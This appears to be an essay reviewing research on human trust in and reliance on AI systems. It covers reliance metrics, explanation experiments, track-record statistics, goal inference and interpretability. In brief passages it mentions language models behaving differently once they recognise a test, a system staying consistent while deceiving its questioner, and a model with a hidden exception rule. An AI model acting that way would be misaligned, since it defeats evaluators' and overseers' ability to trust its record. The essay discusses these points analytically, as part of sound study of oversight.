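A person can be right to trust a system with one thing but not another. *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Miller and colleagues, 2020) therefore describes trust as the belief that a system will keep a particular "contract", such as predicting repayment correctly or not discriminating by race. It calls a system trustworthy with respect to a contract if the system can keep it.

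On one account, trust is warranted only if the system's trustworthiness causes it. Suppose a doctor trusts a diagnostic program because its screens look professional. Its makers may have had a large budget and spent some of it on accuracy too, so the program may well be good. But she would have trusted a bad program with the same screens, so her trust is unwarranted even if the program's diagnoses are always correct.

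This definition suggests an experiment in which a researcher measures how much people trust a system, secretly makes the system better or worse, and measures their trust again. The more their trust changes in response, the more of it was warranted. Jacovi, Miller and colleagues also point out that trust requires risk. Asking people whether they trust a model when they would lose nothing if it were wrong does not measure trust. Many experiments in this field come close to that, because participants stand to lose only a few cents.

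### Measuring reliance

Reliance is easier to observe than trust. One measure is how often people follow correct advice and reject incorrect advice, but someone who agrees with correct advice may have reached the same answer alone.

Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, deal with this by having people answer once before they see the advice and once after. They then count only the cases where the person's first answer and the advice differed in whether they were right:

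switching rate = times a person switched to correct advice / times she was wrong and the advice was right

keeping rate = times a person kept a correct answer / times she was right and the advice was wrong

Suppose a loan officer judges 200 old applications whose outcomes the bank already knows:

| Her first answer | The model's advice | Cases | What she did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 120 | Kept her answer |
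| Wrong | Right | 40 | Switched in 24 |
| Right | Wrong | 20 | Kept her answer in 15 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 20 | Kept her answer |

Her switching rate is 24/40, or 60%, and her keeping rate is 15/20, or 75%. By the simpler measure, she would have followed good advice in 144 of 160 cases, or 90%, but in 120 of those 144 the advice matched the answer she already had.

The example also shows how hard it is for a person and a model to do better together than either does alone. The officer would have got 140 cases right without help and the model gets 160 right, but together they get 159. She corrected the model's mistakes in 15 cases but ignored its correct advice in 16 others. Schemmer and colleagues count reliance as appropriate only if the pair does better than both the person and the model alone, so her reliance narrowly misses their standard.

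Researchers use different standards to judge whether people rely on a system appropriately. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) describes three main views of how to assess appropriate reliance, and reports that there has been little research on how valid they are across fields. Results from two experiments may therefore differ partly because the researchers counted different things as appropriate reliance.

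Schemmer and colleagues tested their measure on 199 people who had to tell genuine hotel reviews from fake ones. All of them got advice from a classifier, and about half also saw LIME's highlighting of the words that had influenced it. The classifier was normally right 86% of the time, but the researchers chose 16 reviews so that it was right on eight of them.

| | Advice only | Advice with highlighting |
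|---|---|---|
| Switching rate | 29.6% | 38.9% |
| Keeping rate | 71.9% | 69.5% |
| Trust in the classifier (out of 7) | 4.45 | 4.40 |
| Accuracy before advice | 55.5% | 53.9% |
| Accuracy after advice | 53.9% | 56.3% |

The rise in the switching rate was only just significant (p = 0.05), and the fall in the keeping rate was not significant. Schemmer and colleagues conclude that the explanations did more than make people follow the advice more often, since following it more often would also have reduced the keeping rate. The data are too limited to support this conclusion because, judging by the test statistics they report, the keeping rate could have fallen by as much as ten points. People were also barely better than chance at spotting fake reviews, so they had little knowledge of their own to check the explanations against.

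Highlighting changed what people did in the experiment without changing how much they said they trusted the classifier. People who trusted it more switched to its advice more often when it was right, but they also gave up more of their own correct answers when it was wrong.

### Watching a system succeed and fail

People form a first impression of a system before they have any experience with it, based on its reputation, gossip or similar machines they have used. This impression often favours the machine. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) cites work by Logg in which people who knew nothing about the quality of some predictions followed them more closely when they seemed to come from an algorithm than from a person.

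A visible mistake can quickly reverse this. In 2015 Dietvorst and colleagues coined the term "algorithm aversion" for people's reluctance to use an algorithm after seeing it err. To keep an early error from reducing people's trust for the rest of their experiment, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues put the cases their model got badly wrong at the end. They also cite evidence that people are more willing to use an algorithm if they can adjust its predictions.

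As people use a system for longer, they may come to trust it for reasons other than individual results. Lee and See describe a study by Zuboff in which workers' trust in new technology depended first on trial and error, then on understanding how the technology operated, and finally on faith. Trusting people are not always careless. In an experiment by Singh and colleagues that Lee and See discuss, people whose questionnaire answers suggested complacency about automation detected 53.4% of its failures, while the others detected 18.7%. Lee and See suggest that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust to what a machine can do, but say this needs more research.

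To decide when to rely on a system, people most need to know where it fails. Suppose a loan model makes 150 mistakes in 1,000 applications. If the mistakes follow no pattern, an officer can't tell which scores to doubt. She does best to follow all of them if the model is more accurate than she is, and none of them if it isn't. But suppose 120 of the mistakes involve the 200 self-employed applicants. The model is then right about only 40% of that group and 96% of everyone else, so she should judge the self-employed herself and leave the rest to the model.

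Menkes, Hallak and Amir (2025), in *"Trust me on this" Explaining Agent Behavior to a Human Terminator*, cite 2019 experiments by Gagan Bansal and others in which people worked better with an AI system if they had an accurate picture of its errors. Their study used a simulated car that drove well in three lanes of a highway and badly in the leftmost one. They showed 160 people five recorded drives, then asked in which of two paused scenes they would take the wheel. People who saw drives chosen to be informative about the car's policy did better than those who saw less informative ones (p = 0.02), and more often recognised the left lane as the place to step in.

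People sometimes draw the wrong conclusion from what they watch. In a pilot for the same study, participants had to recognise an agent from a summary of its driving. If the summary contained a crash, they tended to pick an agent that crashed, even when its speed and lane changes didn't match the summary.

Some people run small tests of their own. In *Trust in Transparency*, Sunny (2025) had seven people submit invented applications to a loan system. One noticed that an income of 30,000 was enough for approval and 25,000 was not, which is a rough counterfactual test. A complaint that an explanation "didn't reflect what the system actually did" also came from comparing the explanation with the system's behaviour. The sample is too small to show how common such testing is. Haritz, Krone and Liebig (2026), in *Addressing Trust in AI Systems through Education*, want schools to teach what AI systems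 can do and where they fail, because people who don't know this tend to judge a system by superficial cues.

### Showing people the formula

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues tested whether showing people how a model works helps them. They studied 1,250 Americans, most of whom had help from a model, as they estimated the prices of New York flats. The model used either two facts about each flat or eight, and some participants could see its formula while others saw only its predictions. All four versions gave the same predictions for ordinary flats, so any difference in what people did came from the presentation.

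People who saw the two-fact formula were clearly the best at guessing what the model would predict, a direct test of simulatability. Yet they followed its predictions no more closely than people who saw the eight-fact model as a black box, though they reported slightly more confidence in it, by 0.25 points on a five-point scale. A second experiment with 750 people and lower prices had similar results, except that the difference in confidence was not significant.

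The last flat was invented, with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The formula added $350,000 for every bathroom, so the predicted price was far too high. People who could see the formula corrected this mistake less than people who couldn't, contrary to the usual hope that transparency helps people catch errors. The difference was modest, at roughly 0.2 standard deviations in the first experiment and 0.3 in the second.

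Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the formula gave people so much to look at that they overlooked the unusual number of bathrooms. Two more experiments supported this. In one, 1,000 people priced all the flats before learning that there would be a model. Those who then saw the formula corrected the model's mistakes better than people shown the formula in the earlier experiments. In the other, a note pointing out that a flat was unusual almost removed the difference between the clear and black-box versions.

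The experiment with two estimates also measured how far people moved towards the model's prediction:

weight of advice = |u₂ − u₁| / |m − u₁|

Here u₁ is the person's first estimate, u₂ the revised one and m the model's prediction. Someone who first guesses $800,000, sees a prediction of $1 million and settles on $900,000 has a weight of advice of 0.5. Showing people the simple formula made no meaningful difference to the weight of advice either.

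These results help reconcile algorithm aversion with the evidence that people rely on machines too much. On ordinary flats, participants would have done better, on average, to copy the model exactly than to adjust its predictions. On a real flat with one bedroom and two bathrooms, they did worse with the model than people who had no model. The same group relied on the model too little where it was good and too much where it was bad. Making them generally more trusting or more sceptical would have fixed one problem and worsened the other.

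### Explanations beside a confidence score

An explanation might still help if it is about the particular case. Gagan Bansal and colleagues tested this in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020) with three tasks: rating beer reviews as positive or negative, doing the same with book reviews, and answering questions from the American law school admission test. About 100 people took part in each version of each task. The AI was about as accurate as the participants, so each had a chance to correct the other's mistakes. Participants earned bonuses that they could not get just by copying the AI.

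The comparison was a demanding one. Everyone who had the AI's help saw its answer and how confident it was, and some also saw an explanation. For beer reviews the average accuracy was:

| | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| People alone | 82% |
| AI alone | 84% |
| People with the AI's answer and confidence | 89% |
| The same, with the most influential words highlighted | 88% |

People and AI together did better than either alone, but adding an explanation did not significantly improve their performance. The figures are precise enough that any real benefit is unlikely to exceed about one percentage point. Explanations brought no significant improvement on the other two tasks either. For the law school questions, the explanations were short arguments adapted from a preparation book or written by one of the researchers, so poor machine writing does not explain the result.

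The average combines two opposite effects. On beer reviews and law school questions, explaining the AI's preferred answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. An explanation that helped people tell good advice from bad would have improved accuracy in both cases.

Other kinds of explanation can have the same effect. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) used Schemmer and colleagues' two rates to compare explanations that list influential features with explanations that show similar examples. People who saw examples had a higher switching rate than people who saw only features (by 0.3% to 32.9%, 99% confidence interval) and a lower keeping rate than people who saw no explanation (by 1.0% to 24.6%, 95% confidence interval). Both differences would be expected if examples simply made the advice more persuasive.

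### Pooled results

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined more than 300 results from over 100 experiments. On average, people working with AI did worse than whichever of the two was better alone, by 0.23 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). The combination did better than either alone when people outperformed the AI, but worse than the AI alone when the AI outperformed people. The loan officer fits this pattern, since she got 159 cases right with a model that would have got 160 right without her.

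*AutoAnalysis* (2026) updates this analysis, using AI agents to find and read the studies and extract the results. It estimates the average loss at 0.35 standard deviations (0.18 to 0.52). The two intervals overlap a good deal, so the larger figure doesn't show that people have become worse at using AI.

Neither figure isolates the effect of explanations. *Does More Advice Help?* (2024) cites an earlier meta-analysis that did, which found no significant difference between the decisions people made with AI advice alone and those they made with advice and explanations. *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) similarly concludes that explanations failed to produce appropriate reliance in most experiments and made reliance worse in many, though they clearly helped in a few.

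### Experiments from 2026

Newer systems explain their outputs in fluent sentences instead of highlighted words. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) tested such explanations on people taking advice from an AI system that combines several kinds of data. Some received a single recommendation and others a separate one for each kind of data, with or without an explanation. Explanations raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points for single recommendations and by 3.8 points for separate ones.

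There was no sign that the explanations helped people recognise bad advice, even though this result looks like a small success. People overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% of the time with them, a difference that chance could easily produce. Explanations also made people more likely to follow the advice by about the same amount whether it was right or wrong.

Explanations can make people's decisions more accurate overall without improving their judgement, if most of the advice is good. Suppose a system is right 80% of the time, and explanations make people follow it five percentage points more often, whether it is right or wrong. They gain four points of accuracy from the good advice and lose one from the bad, for a net gain of three. If the system later became wrong more often than right, the same explanations would do harm.

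*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) compared what people said about relying on an AI system with how often they followed its recommendation. The correlation was 0.425, so what they said accounted for only about 18% of the variation in their behaviour. A questionnaire about trust is therefore a poor substitute for observing people's decisions.

Participants in that study could also use the AI's explanations and the evidence underlying them. Those who used the explanations more reported relying on the system more, while those who used the evidence more reported relying on it less. Checking the evidence may have made people more sceptical, or sceptical people may have been more inclined to check it. The correlation can't show which, but it suggests that reading an explanation and checking the evidence are quite different activities, even though designers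 often offer them together.

### Explaining an unfavourable ruling

Explanations can have a much larger effect on trust than on judgement. Researchers from University College Dublin and Trinity College Dublin asked 859 UK adults to imagine that a court had ruled against them with the help of AI. According to ResponseSource's *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions* (2026), a press release about the study, one group got an explanation of how the AI worked, another got one of how it had reached its recommendation, and a third got none.

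On a seven-point scale, participants' confidence that the process was reliable averaged 2.82 without an explanation and 4.22 with one. Their emotional trust in the process rose from 2.72 to 3.60. Their intention to appeal fell from 5.26 to 4.46 if they had read how the AI worked, and to 4.33 if they had read how it reached its recommendation.

Explanations apparently increased trust mainly because people felt the court had treated them with respect, a feeling that accounted for 61% to 72% of the link. Feeling respected has some value in itself, since people have good reason to want a court to take them seriously. But a respectful court can still be wrong, and the reported results don't separate sound rulings from unsound ones, so we can't tell from them whether the extra trust was warranted.

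Fewer appeals are a benefit only if the people who give up had weak cases. If explanations discourage appeals equally after right and wrong rulings, the courts would save time, but more of the wrong rulings would stand. Researchers could test for this by giving some participants a seriously flawed ruling and seeing whether the explanation makes them trust the ruling less, much as Jacovi, Miller and colleagues propose. Real litigants may also behave differently from people only imagining a defeat.

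### Why a persuasive explanation can mislead

Most explanations of an AI system's advice give reasons to accept it. In an example from Gagan Bansal and colleagues, the AI wrongly rated a book review as positive, and the explanation highlighted the review's most positive sentence. A reader who stopped there could miss the negative ending. The highlighting may have been faithful, in that the sentence did cause the rating, but it would still have drawn the reader's attention away from the evidence that the rating was wrong.

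People may also treat the mere presence of an explanation as a sign of competence, a possibility that Schemmer and colleagues take from work by Buçinca and others. Long, fluent explanations make this worse. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) cites findings that people tend to believe plausible-sounding explanations without checking closely whether they are accurate or even consistent. Similarly, the volunteers who tried to predict GPT-4's answers became much more confident after reading its explanations but hardly more accurate.

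*Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) cites evidence that people who agree with an AI system's conclusion may examine its reasoning less. For example, a loan officer who already suspects that an applicant is a bad risk will probably not look hard at an explanation that supports her view, though this is when a second opinion could be most useful.

### Making advice easier to check

An explanation improves judgement if it makes a wrong answer easier to recognise. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos et al., 2022) studied this with mazes, where an AI system suggests which exit is correct. Checking the suggestion without help means solving the maze, which is slow if the maze is large. An easily understood explanation makes checking much easier, as when a chess program justifies a move by showing the moves it expects to follow. Explanations of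 this sort can reduce over-reliance on the system.

On this view, people who accept advice without checking it are often saving effort, and a good explanation makes checking easier. This may be why highlighted words help so little. Seeing which words led the classifier to call a hotel review fake doesn't help a reader work out whether it really is fake.

Some designs direct people's attention to the cases that need it. The note about unusual flats did this, and it worked because the designers knew in advance which flats were unusual. Gagan Bansal and colleagues instead used the AI's confidence to choose what to explain. Their "adaptive" explanations supported only the AI's answer when its confidence was high, and also supported the next most likely answer when it was low. People then agreed with the AI less often when its confidence was low, as intended, but their overall accuracy did not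 significantly improve. One likely reason is that the AI made some of its mistakes with high confidence, and people got no warning of those.

*Adjust for Trust* proposes showing an explanation that supports the system's advice only when the user's trust is low. At those times she is more likely to read the explanation critically and may be about to reject useful advice. The system would have to track her trust from one decision to the next, and a designer who wanted her compliance more than her good judgement could use the same technique to wear down justified doubts.

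A simpler approach is to make people think before they see the advice, for example by requiring them to give their own answer first. Researchers call such methods cognitive forcing functions, and Buçinca and colleagues reported in 2021 that they can reduce over-reliance. But people may become attached to their first answer. Schemmer and colleagues think this could be one reason their participants so seldom switched to correct advice, and *Does More Advice Help?* notes that forcing functions reduce over-reliance but increase under-reliance. A bank that loses far more on a bad loan than it earns on a good one might accept more under-reliance if its model is too lenient. If the model is too strict, the same design could help officers approve applicants it wrongly rejects.

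## Whether a good record is enough to justify trust

A loan officer who follows the bank's model because it has usually been right trusts its record. Experiments on reliance can show whether she follows it too often or too rarely, but not whether a good record would justify her trust when nobody at the bank knows how the model works. Several philosophers and computer scientists think it would. Others want a model whose rule people can read, or at least some evidence of how an opaque model works internally.

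### Treatments that worked before anyone knew why

Medicine is the usual precedent for trusting results without an explanation. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for most of a century before anyone understood its mechanism, and they have used lithium to stabilise mood for decades although nobody is sure why it works. They had good reason to use both drugs, because patients got better. Afroogh and colleagues make the same point about acetaminophen (paracetamol), which clinical testing has shown to be effective although its mechanism is still partly unknown.

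Plausible explanations have also misled doctors. Surgeons long preferred to treat breast cancer by removing as much tissue as possible because they believed this made the cancer less likely to return. Clinical trials eventually showed that it did not, but by then many women had undergone more drastic surgery than they needed.

A drug needs more than some good results to be trusted. Regulators approve it for particular illnesses, after trials that compare it with other treatments, and they watch for harm afterwards. The pneumonia model that rated people with asthma as lower risk shows why the particular use matters. It may well have been right about who would die under the hospital's usual care, since that care included extra treatment for people with asthma. Even a perfect record of predicting those deaths would not justify using the model to decide which patients could go home.

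In *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021) add that aspirin works the same way from year to year, while many algorithms change as they take in new data. An algorithm's old record may therefore reveal little about how it behaves now.

### Reliable processes

Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, defend opaque medical systems using computational reliabilism, a theory of justified belief. On this view, a doctor can be justified in believing a diagnosis if a reliable process produced it, even if no human could follow the steps. Past results are only part of the evidence for reliability. Durán and Formanek (2018) also list formal checks of the program, tests of whether its results still hold when the assumptions change slightly, and expert knowledge of the field.

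Durán and Jongsma doubt that explanations could justify trust instead. Suppose a program classifies moles as cancerous or harmless, and a second program explains its answers by the size, shape and colour of each mole. In their view, the explanation only shifts the problem, because the doctor now needs a reason to believe the second program, which may be just as opaque as the first.

This argument proves less than it seems to, because by the standard of reliabilism, a good record could justify believing the second program just as it could the first. If the second program attributes a diagnosis to colour, someone can test this by changing the colour in the picture and running the classifier again. If its explanations keep passing such tests, it has a good record too.

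Durán and Jongsma do not think a system's reliability settles what a doctor should do. She may be justified in believing that a patient has cancer but not in giving him chemotherapy, because that decision depends partly on what he wants. Véliz and colleagues reply that belief and action are hard to separate. A system that recommends a course of chemotherapy may have a built-in judgement about how much pain a longer life is worth, and neither doctor nor patient can find out what that judgement is.

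A system's record covers only what someone chose to count as success. In *AI, Trust, and Teaming*, Wood (2026) gives the example of a military targeting system that might find and hit enemy vehicles every time but take no account of civilians nearby. A more cautious system would hit fewer targets and so look less reliable, but an army that respects the laws of war should prefer it.

### Running the system at will

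Shen (2022), in *Trust in AI*, makes a bolder claim. He argues that being able to run an opaque system at will is both necessary and sufficient for working out whether to trust it. He adopts the idea of a contract from Jacovi, Miller and colleagues and spells out what one must specify: the kinds of case the system will face, the tasks it must do and a standard of success. How far to trust the system is then a matter of estimating

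P(the system meets the contract | evidence about its behaviour)

Shen calls each piece of evidence a "behaviour certificate", which pairs an observation with a conclusion. For example, a tester might observe that a model classifies a picture correctly but gets it wrong when it is rotated, and conclude that the model will misread other rotated pictures. Shen suggests grading certificates from 1 to 5 on how well the conclusion follows, how relevant it is to the contract and how easy it is to understand. A mathematical proof about a model might score 5 for correctness but only 1 or 2 for relevance.

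His argument for sufficiency is that whether a system meets a contract depends entirely on its outputs, and anyone who can run it on any input can gather evidence about those. Knowledge of its internals helps only by improving predictions of the outputs. His argument for necessity is that reading the code stops being enough as programs become complex. Programmers test code even when they can read it, and the computer scientist Donald Knuth once warned readers about bugs in a program because he had only proved it correct, not tried it.

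Shen's definitions imply that a good record is enough to justify trust, but only for someone who can run the system on the cases that matter. A bank can run its model on last year's applications but not on next year's. Shen accepts that people must then infer what the system will do, and that looking inside can help. If engineers find that an image classifier recognises chocolate sauce by the spoon beside it, they can predict that it will miss sauce without a spoon, even before anyone has collected such pictures. He also accepts that reading the model may be enough when both it and the contract are simple, so his claim that running the model is necessary doesn't hold in every case.

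Inspecting a system is one way to predict its behaviour, and running it shows whether the prediction was right. But most of the people affected can't do either. An applicant refused by a bank has to trust the bank as well as its model, and Shen treats these as separate problems. He compares the situation to nuclear weapons, which other countries may trust to work as advertised without trusting the government that owns them.

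### Certificates and conversations

Afroogh and colleagues want qualified experts to test AI systems on everyone else's behalf. They would replace the black box with a "behavioral box", a system whose outputs people can observe and verify even though its mechanism stays hidden. Users would rely on its outputs as patients rely on a prescription, because they trust the professionals who approved it. They would not need to understand the system or even trust it themselves. The proposal includes standard tests for each field, review panels, certificates that record how a system performed under controlled conditions, and continuing audits in different settings.

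This works only if the experts can recognise a wrong output. Afroogh and colleagues cite a study of 457 clinicians diagnosing acute respiratory failure, in which biased AI advice with explanations reduced accuracy by 9.1 percentage points. They use it as evidence against explanations, which did not help the clinicians notice the bias. But the study also suggests that a panel of experts reviewing outputs one at a time could approve faulty ones, so the panel would need to know what later happened to the patients.

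The behavioural scientist Nick Chater, in an article for Warwick Business School, proposes getting to know an AI system the way people get to know each other. Nobody can inspect a colleague's neurons, and her account of why she did something may be a plausible story made up afterwards, since people often have no access to the mental processes behind their choices. Others learn to trust her by asking for reasons, changing the assumptions, checking whether her answers are consistent and reminding her of what she said yesterday. Chater recommends doing the same with AI systems throughout their use, not only in safety tests before release.

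Questioning of this kind can expose bad explanations. GPT-5.2, for example, abandoned its stated principle in the driving dilemma when Mayne and colleagues swapped the genders of the people at risk. But passing such a check is weaker evidence than failing it. Chater acknowledges that a capable system could stay coherent and consistent throughout a long conversation and still be unreliable or trying to deceive its questioner. He thinks understanding a system's internals still matters a great deal for safety.

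### What a clean record proves

Statistics can show how much a clean record establishes under ideal conditions. Suppose testers run a system n times and it never fails. If the runs are independent and the true failure rate is p, the chance of such a record is (1 − p)ⁿ. The "95% upper bound" is the failure rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

After 3,000 runs without a failure, the upper bound on the system's failure rate is 3/3,000, or one in 1,000. If the true rate were any higher, a clean record of that length would come up less than one time in 20. If people then use the system a million times a day, the record is compatible with as many as 1,000 failures daily.

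| Runs without a failure | Upper bound on the failure rate | Failures per million uses at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 |

The true rate may be far below the bound, or even zero. But testers who want evidence that a system fails no more than once a day at this scale need about three million clean runs. If they see a single failure in 3,000 runs, the bound rises to about 1,600 failures a day. How many failures are acceptable depends on the harm each one does. A thousand failures would hardly matter in a system that recommends films but could kill people in one that sets drug doses.

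The runs also have to be independent. Suppose the 3,000 runs consist of 300 questions, each asked ten times. If the system always handles a given question the same way, the repeats add no information, and the testers have only 300 trials. The bound is then 1%, ten times as high as they thought.

### When conditions change

The bound holds only for the mixture of cases that the testers sampled. Suppose 1% of a bank's applicants are self-employed, and the loan model gets 5% of them wrong but makes no other mistakes. Its overall failure rate is 0.05%, so it has a 22% chance of passing 3,000 test cases without an error. Then the bank advertises to self-employed people, and they become 40% of applicants. The unchanged model now fails in 2% of cases, which is 20 times the bound.

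Véliz and colleagues imagine something similar in medicine. A system learns that patients from one postcode with a toxic factory tend to have serious cancer. When a scan is unclear, it diagnoses those patients with a severe form, and it is usually right. Five years later the factory closes, and the extra risk disappears. The system keeps giving the same diagnosis, and some patients have surgery they don't need.

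This has happened with real systems too. Shen says developers of early medical models often made the mistake of testing them on patients from one hospital and concluding that they would do well at another. Afroogh and colleagues mention models for predicting sepsis that turned out to be detecting patterns in the hospital's workflow, not signs of the disease. Such a model could build up an excellent record, then fail when the hospital changed its routine. Shen also cites the crash of Turkish Airlines Flight 1951, whose pilots kept relying on the autopilot after an altimeter had failed. A long record of safe landings with working altimeters was no evidence of how the autopilot would behave with a faulty one.

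Some mistakes never enter the record. If surgeons remove a tumour that would never have harmed the patient, she recovers and the case looks like a success. Véliz and colleagues think that only randomised trials can reveal such overtreatment. Similarly, banks never learn whether the people they turn away would have repaid, so a model could reject thousands of good borrowers without harming its record. To find out, the bank would have to lend to a random sample of the applicants it would otherwise reject.

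A language model that recognises a test may behave differently in ordinary use. Some users also look for inputs that make the system fail, and a random sample of past cases does not represent these users.

### Machines that agree until they don't

Ashby's sealed box showed that different circuits can behave identically forever, which need not trouble anyone who cares only about the outputs. In 1956 the American mathematician Edward Moore proved a result that is more worrying for users. For any machine with a finite number of internal states, and any finite set of experiments on it, there is another machine that would give the same results in those experiments but behave differently in some further one.

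Two boxes each have one button and one lamp. Box A lights the lamp at every press. Box B counts the presses, lights the lamp for the first 1,000 and leaves it dark from then on. Someone who has pressed the button 1,000 times has seen the same behaviour from either box. Another 1,000 presses would distinguish these two boxes, but would not distinguish box A from a box that lights the lamp for the first 2,000 presses and then stops.

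An extra assumption can make the question answerable again. Suppose the investigator knows that the box has at most 100 internal states and that each press moves it to a state that depends only on the previous one. Within 100 presses, the box must have either visited every state or started to repeat. If the lamp has lit on all 100 presses, it will always light. Moore proved a more general result for machines with several inputs. An investigator can work out such a machine's behaviour completely with a finite experiment if they know its maximum number of states and know that it can always get from any state to any other.

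For real computers, this limit is far too high to help. The number of possible states of one kilobyte of memory has more than 2,400 digits. A loan model that keeps no memory of earlier applicants can't count like box B, but someone would still have to test every possible application. Investigators therefore rely on other assumptions, for example that similar applicants get similar scores. These are often reasonable, but the record can't prove them. Bilodeau and colleagues' formula for detecting an effect also depended on knowing how fast the output could change.

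### Opposite goals, identical behaviour

Goals are even harder to establish from behaviour. In 2018 Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann studied what an observer can infer about an agent's goal when the agent may be bad at pursuing it. The observer sees only the agent's policy, which results from a hidden reward (how much the agent values each outcome) and a hidden "planner" (how it turns those values into choices). Many different pairs of reward and planner produce the same policy.

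For example, suppose a delivery robot reaches a junction and turns left towards its charger. It could also go straight on along a corridor or turn right towards some stairs. Three accounts fit what it does:

| Supposed goal | Value of left | Value of straight on | Value of right | How the robot chooses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach the charger | 10 | 2 | 0 | Takes the highest value |
| Avoid the charger | −10 | −2 | 0 | Takes the lowest value |
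| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | Follows a fixed rule to turn left here |

A robot that perfectly pursues the charger and one that tries to avoid it but always makes the worst choice will both turn left. They will also agree at every other junction, because reversing all the values and picking the lowest gives the same choice as picking the highest original value. The account with no goal also fits every turn if its fixed rule covers every junction. No amount of further observation can decide between the three accounts.

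The difference matters a great deal to a developer who plans to improve how the robot makes decisions, though not to someone who only wants to predict its next turn. If the robot wants to avoid its charger but habitually chooses the worst option, correcting that habit would make it start avoiding the charger. Armstrong and Mindermann were mainly concerned with machines that learn what people want by watching them. If a man gambles away his wages, for example, such a machine has to infer whether he wants to gamble or wants to stop and can't.

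Armstrong and Mindermann showed that choosing the simplest account doesn't solve the problem. A full description of the agent's behaviour becomes one of these empty accounts with a very small addition, such as a statement that the agent wants to do exactly what it does. The true account of a person is probably more complicated, because it would have to include real desires and a long list of particular weaknesses.

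To infer an agent's goal, observers need to assume something about how well it chooses. If they assume that the robot picks the best option whenever the choice is easy, its left turn shows that its goal is to reach the charger, and they can treat some of its stranger choices as mistakes. The intentional stance includes such an assumption, since it treats the agent as rational. Developers may also know which behaviour they rewarded in training, which is evidence about the goal but not proof. Internal access alone may not reveal the goal. An engineer who finds the numbers −10, −2 and 0 inside the robot, and sees it choose the lowest, still has to decide whether a low number marks a good option or a bad one.

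### Models that people can read

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that people should stop trying to explain opaque models used for high-stakes decisions and use models they can read instead. One of her examples predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again within two years. It predicts an arrest for three groups:

- men aged 18 to 20
- people aged 21 to 23 with two or three previous offences
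- anyone with more than three previous offences

The rules predict no arrest for everyone else. On data from Florida, they were about as accurate as the American risk tool that used 137 variables.

People can find out how a model like this treats an unusual case without a long track record. Anyone can see that it predicts an arrest for a 19-year-old man with no previous offences, and can object before a court applies the model to him. A defendant can also check that the court has his age and criminal record right, which is much harder when a score depends on more than a hundred entries. People still need a track record to find out how often the model's predictions come true.

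Rudin denies that opaque models are generally more accurate. She finds that readable models usually do about as well when the data consist of meaningful facts, such as age and number of offences. She also argues that if many different models fit the data almost equally well, at least one of them is likely to be simple. Shen replies that the best models for many other important problems are opaque. Nobody has written a short list of rules that can recognise faces or answer questions in ordinary language, for example. Shen also argues that a black box that clearly outperforms a readable model deserves more trust.

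Rudin's argument is therefore strong for the bank, because its data are the kind she has in mind. The bank should at least find out whether a readable model predicts repayment as well as its opaque one. Staff would still need to be careful with a readable model, since people who could see a simple formula for flat prices were worse at catching its mistake about bathrooms than people who could not.

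A medical AI system that is less accurate on a test set might still produce better results for patients if doctors used it more sensibly. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI*, an article in the *Hastings Center Report*, argues on similar grounds that even approximate explanations of an opaque system can improve doctors' working understanding of it, make doctors and AI more accurate together and help doctors justify their decisions. The experiments on reliance offer little general support for the claim about accuracy, but the other two claims don't depend on it.

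### Evidence from inside

For systems too large to write as a list of rules, internal evidence might distinguish between rules that produce the same results in every test. Suppose two loan models are identical except that one approves anybody who asks for exactly £41,739.26. There are ten million possible amounts up to £100,000, so 3,000 tests of randomly chosen amounts would have a 0.03% chance of including that one. Somebody who could read the model's rule would find the exception without guessing the amount.

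Researchers disagree about how close they are to reading large networks in this way. In October 2026 Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the AI company Goodfire who had long been pessimistic about understanding networks in detail, published a post arguing that they may be much easier to read than people thought. His main example, described in a news report by Newsroom America (2026), is a neuron in an early image-recognition network that responded to both cars and cats. This seemed to be a sign of hopeless complexity, but Cammarata now thinks the neuron was detecting a V shape that cars and cats share.

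The report also quotes sceptics. Chris Potts of Stanford University considers the post little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, which studies the theory of AI safety, wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the best models. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* (2026), Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind also disputes Cammarata's claim that most neurons are readable.

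Even if Cammarata is right that the neuron detects a V shape, that doesn't show what the rest of the network does with the information. Karvonen and colleagues also found that the tools that read activations didn't improve their predictions of how a model would respond to an edited prompt. Methods that examine a large model's internals can't yet replace a record of its behaviour.

Inspecting a system can give researchers reason to distrust it even if it has a good record. One discovery, such as the classifier's reliance on spoons, is enough to show that a system will fail in certain cases. Finding nothing wrong is much weaker evidence that the system is reliable if researchers understand only a tiny part of it. Shen similarly thinks that inspection is especially useful for revealing a system's limits, and that even dozens of reassuring discoveries would not prove that it will perform well.

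### A double standard

Defenders of opaque systems accuse their critics of demanding more from machines than from people. Zerilli makes this charge when he compares machines with human officials, and he also made it with three colleagues in 2019. They pointed out that the reasons people give may leave out biases they don't know they have, and argued that asking for a full account of a machine's internals sets an unrealistically high standard. Wood likewise observes that people trust each other without seeing into each other's minds.

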